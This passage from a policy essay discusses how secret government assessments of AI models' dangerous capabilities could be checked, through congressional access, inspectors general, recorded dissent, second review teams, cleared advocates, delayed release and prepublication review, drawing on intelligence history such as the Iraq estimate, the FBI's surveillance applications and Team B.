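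Senator Mark Warner signed the senators' August letter even though he is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). In it, the senators asked basic questions, such as which officials decide whether a model is dangerous. Warner may already have had some of the answers in secret and wanted them on the public record, but the letter suggests that his committee wasn't getting everything it needed. As a Democrat in a Republican Senate, he needed the majority's help to force officials to reply. Presidents can also claim a right to withhold internal discussions before a decision is made, which is when a warning from Congress would be most useful.

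Access also does little good if members don't read the documents. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary of the classified estimate on Iraq before voting on the war.

Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from the inside, have a better record of finding errors in secret documents. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Judges on the secret surveillance court had approved all four. The inspector general's staff then looked at 29 applications from other cases and found apparent errors in all 25 for which the FBI could produce the supporting files.

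The NSA's inspector general could check AI tests in a similar way, by comparing the reported scores with the testers' logs or asking whether every company was treated the same. But the report on the FBI came out more than two years after the applications. Few auditors could tell whether a hacking task was realistic. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

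Unclassified summaries let more people check an assessment, but officials decide what goes into them. The Iraq white paper would have been more honest if the agencies that disagreed had been able to approve its wording. AI advisers should be able to approve the wording of any public account of their advice. A useful summary of a model test would give the test's date, level of confidence and main limits, with the sensitive evidence in a classified annex. The senators asked for their answers in this form.

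The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Establishes Intelligence Transparency Council* describes a council that the Director of National Intelligence set up in 2016 so that all 17 intelligence agencies could choose together which subjects to be more open about. It mostly met in private, and every member represented an agency. Such a council can stop one agency from blocking a harmless disclosure, but it is less likely to publish something that embarrasses all of them. Officials can also stop publishing altogether, as they reportedly did with CAISI's reports in June.

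Recording dissent takes almost no effort. Joint American intelligence estimates already include it, and the NSA could do the same when it designates a model. If the head of CISA thought the NSA had underrated a model, the assessment would include that objection and the reasons for it. Sending every dissent automatically to the intelligence committees would prevent the NSA from keeping it to itself.

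A second cleared team can find mistakes that the first team would never notice in its own work, and comparing the two teams' findings can show roughly how many mistakes remain. Suppose the NSA's reviewers find 12 flaws in a test, and another team, working separately, finds 10, including 6 that the reviewers also found. The second team caught half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably catches about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about 4 that both missed. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will find the flaws that are easy to spot.

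A second team's conclusions depend on who is chosen for it. In 1976 the CIA gave a group of outside experts, known as Team B, the secret evidence that its own analysts had used to judge Soviet strength. Most of the group already believed that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and the group concluded that it was. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it turned out to have. A second team for AI should therefore include people who disagree with one another, and the agency whose work it reviews shouldn't choose them.

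An expert with a security clearance could also argue a company's side. Since 2015 the surveillance court has had a group of outside lawyers and technical specialists who can see secret evidence and question the government's case. A similar expert could have examined the jailbreak finding in June without showing it to Anthropic. In an emergency, officials could restrict a model first and hold a hearing within a few days. The senators also asked about notice, the right to submit technical evidence, and appeals.

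Delayed release is the easiest way to let all outside experts check the work, but the usual delays are far too long for AI. The government did not release the General Advisory Committee's 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb until 1974. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones in hacking within months, so a year-old score would be of little use to an attacker. The NSA could publish old scores and designations while keeping the tasks secret for as long as it used them. Researchers could then check whether models that fell just short of the threshold later caused serious damage. Intelligence that might expose an informant would have to stay secret much longer.

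### What cleared advisers may publish

Cleared advisers could do some of this checking if they were free to write about it later. But the secrecy agreement for compartmented intelligence requires them to submit anything they write on related subjects for government review before publishing it, even after they stop advising. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take all the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had skipped this review, even though the government did not argue that the book contained any secrets. Five former officials challenged the system in 2019, but the courts dismissed their case.

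Reviewers are supposed to remove secrets and leave criticism alone, but the two can be difficult to separate. Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent, had opposed the CIA's brutal interrogations. The FBI approved his book, but the CIA demanded heavy cuts, including some to material that was already public, before it came out in 2011. After a lawsuit, the CIA dropped most of its objections, and Soufan published a fuller version in 2020.

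Reading secret reports could cause trouble even for an AI researcher who doesn't want to criticize anyone. Suppose a professor is already working on a cheaper way to train models and then reads a classified report that a Chinese laboratory has made a similar method work. If the professor later tries to publish the work, reviewers may suspect that the idea came from the report or worry that the paper would confirm that the method works. A delay of several months could let another group publish first, which would also hurt graduate students who never saw the report.

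Advisers can protect themselves a little by keeping dated, unclassified records of their research before they receive a briefing, and by refusing briefings on the subjects they most want to write about. Governments could do more by setting a short deadline for reviewing technical papers, requiring a reason for each cut, and sending appeals to someone outside the agency concerned.

An adviser who discovers that officials have misrepresented secret advice can't simply correct them in a newspaper. The lawful route is usually to tell an inspector general or an intelligence committee. Both can investigate, but they may not be able to tell the public what they find.
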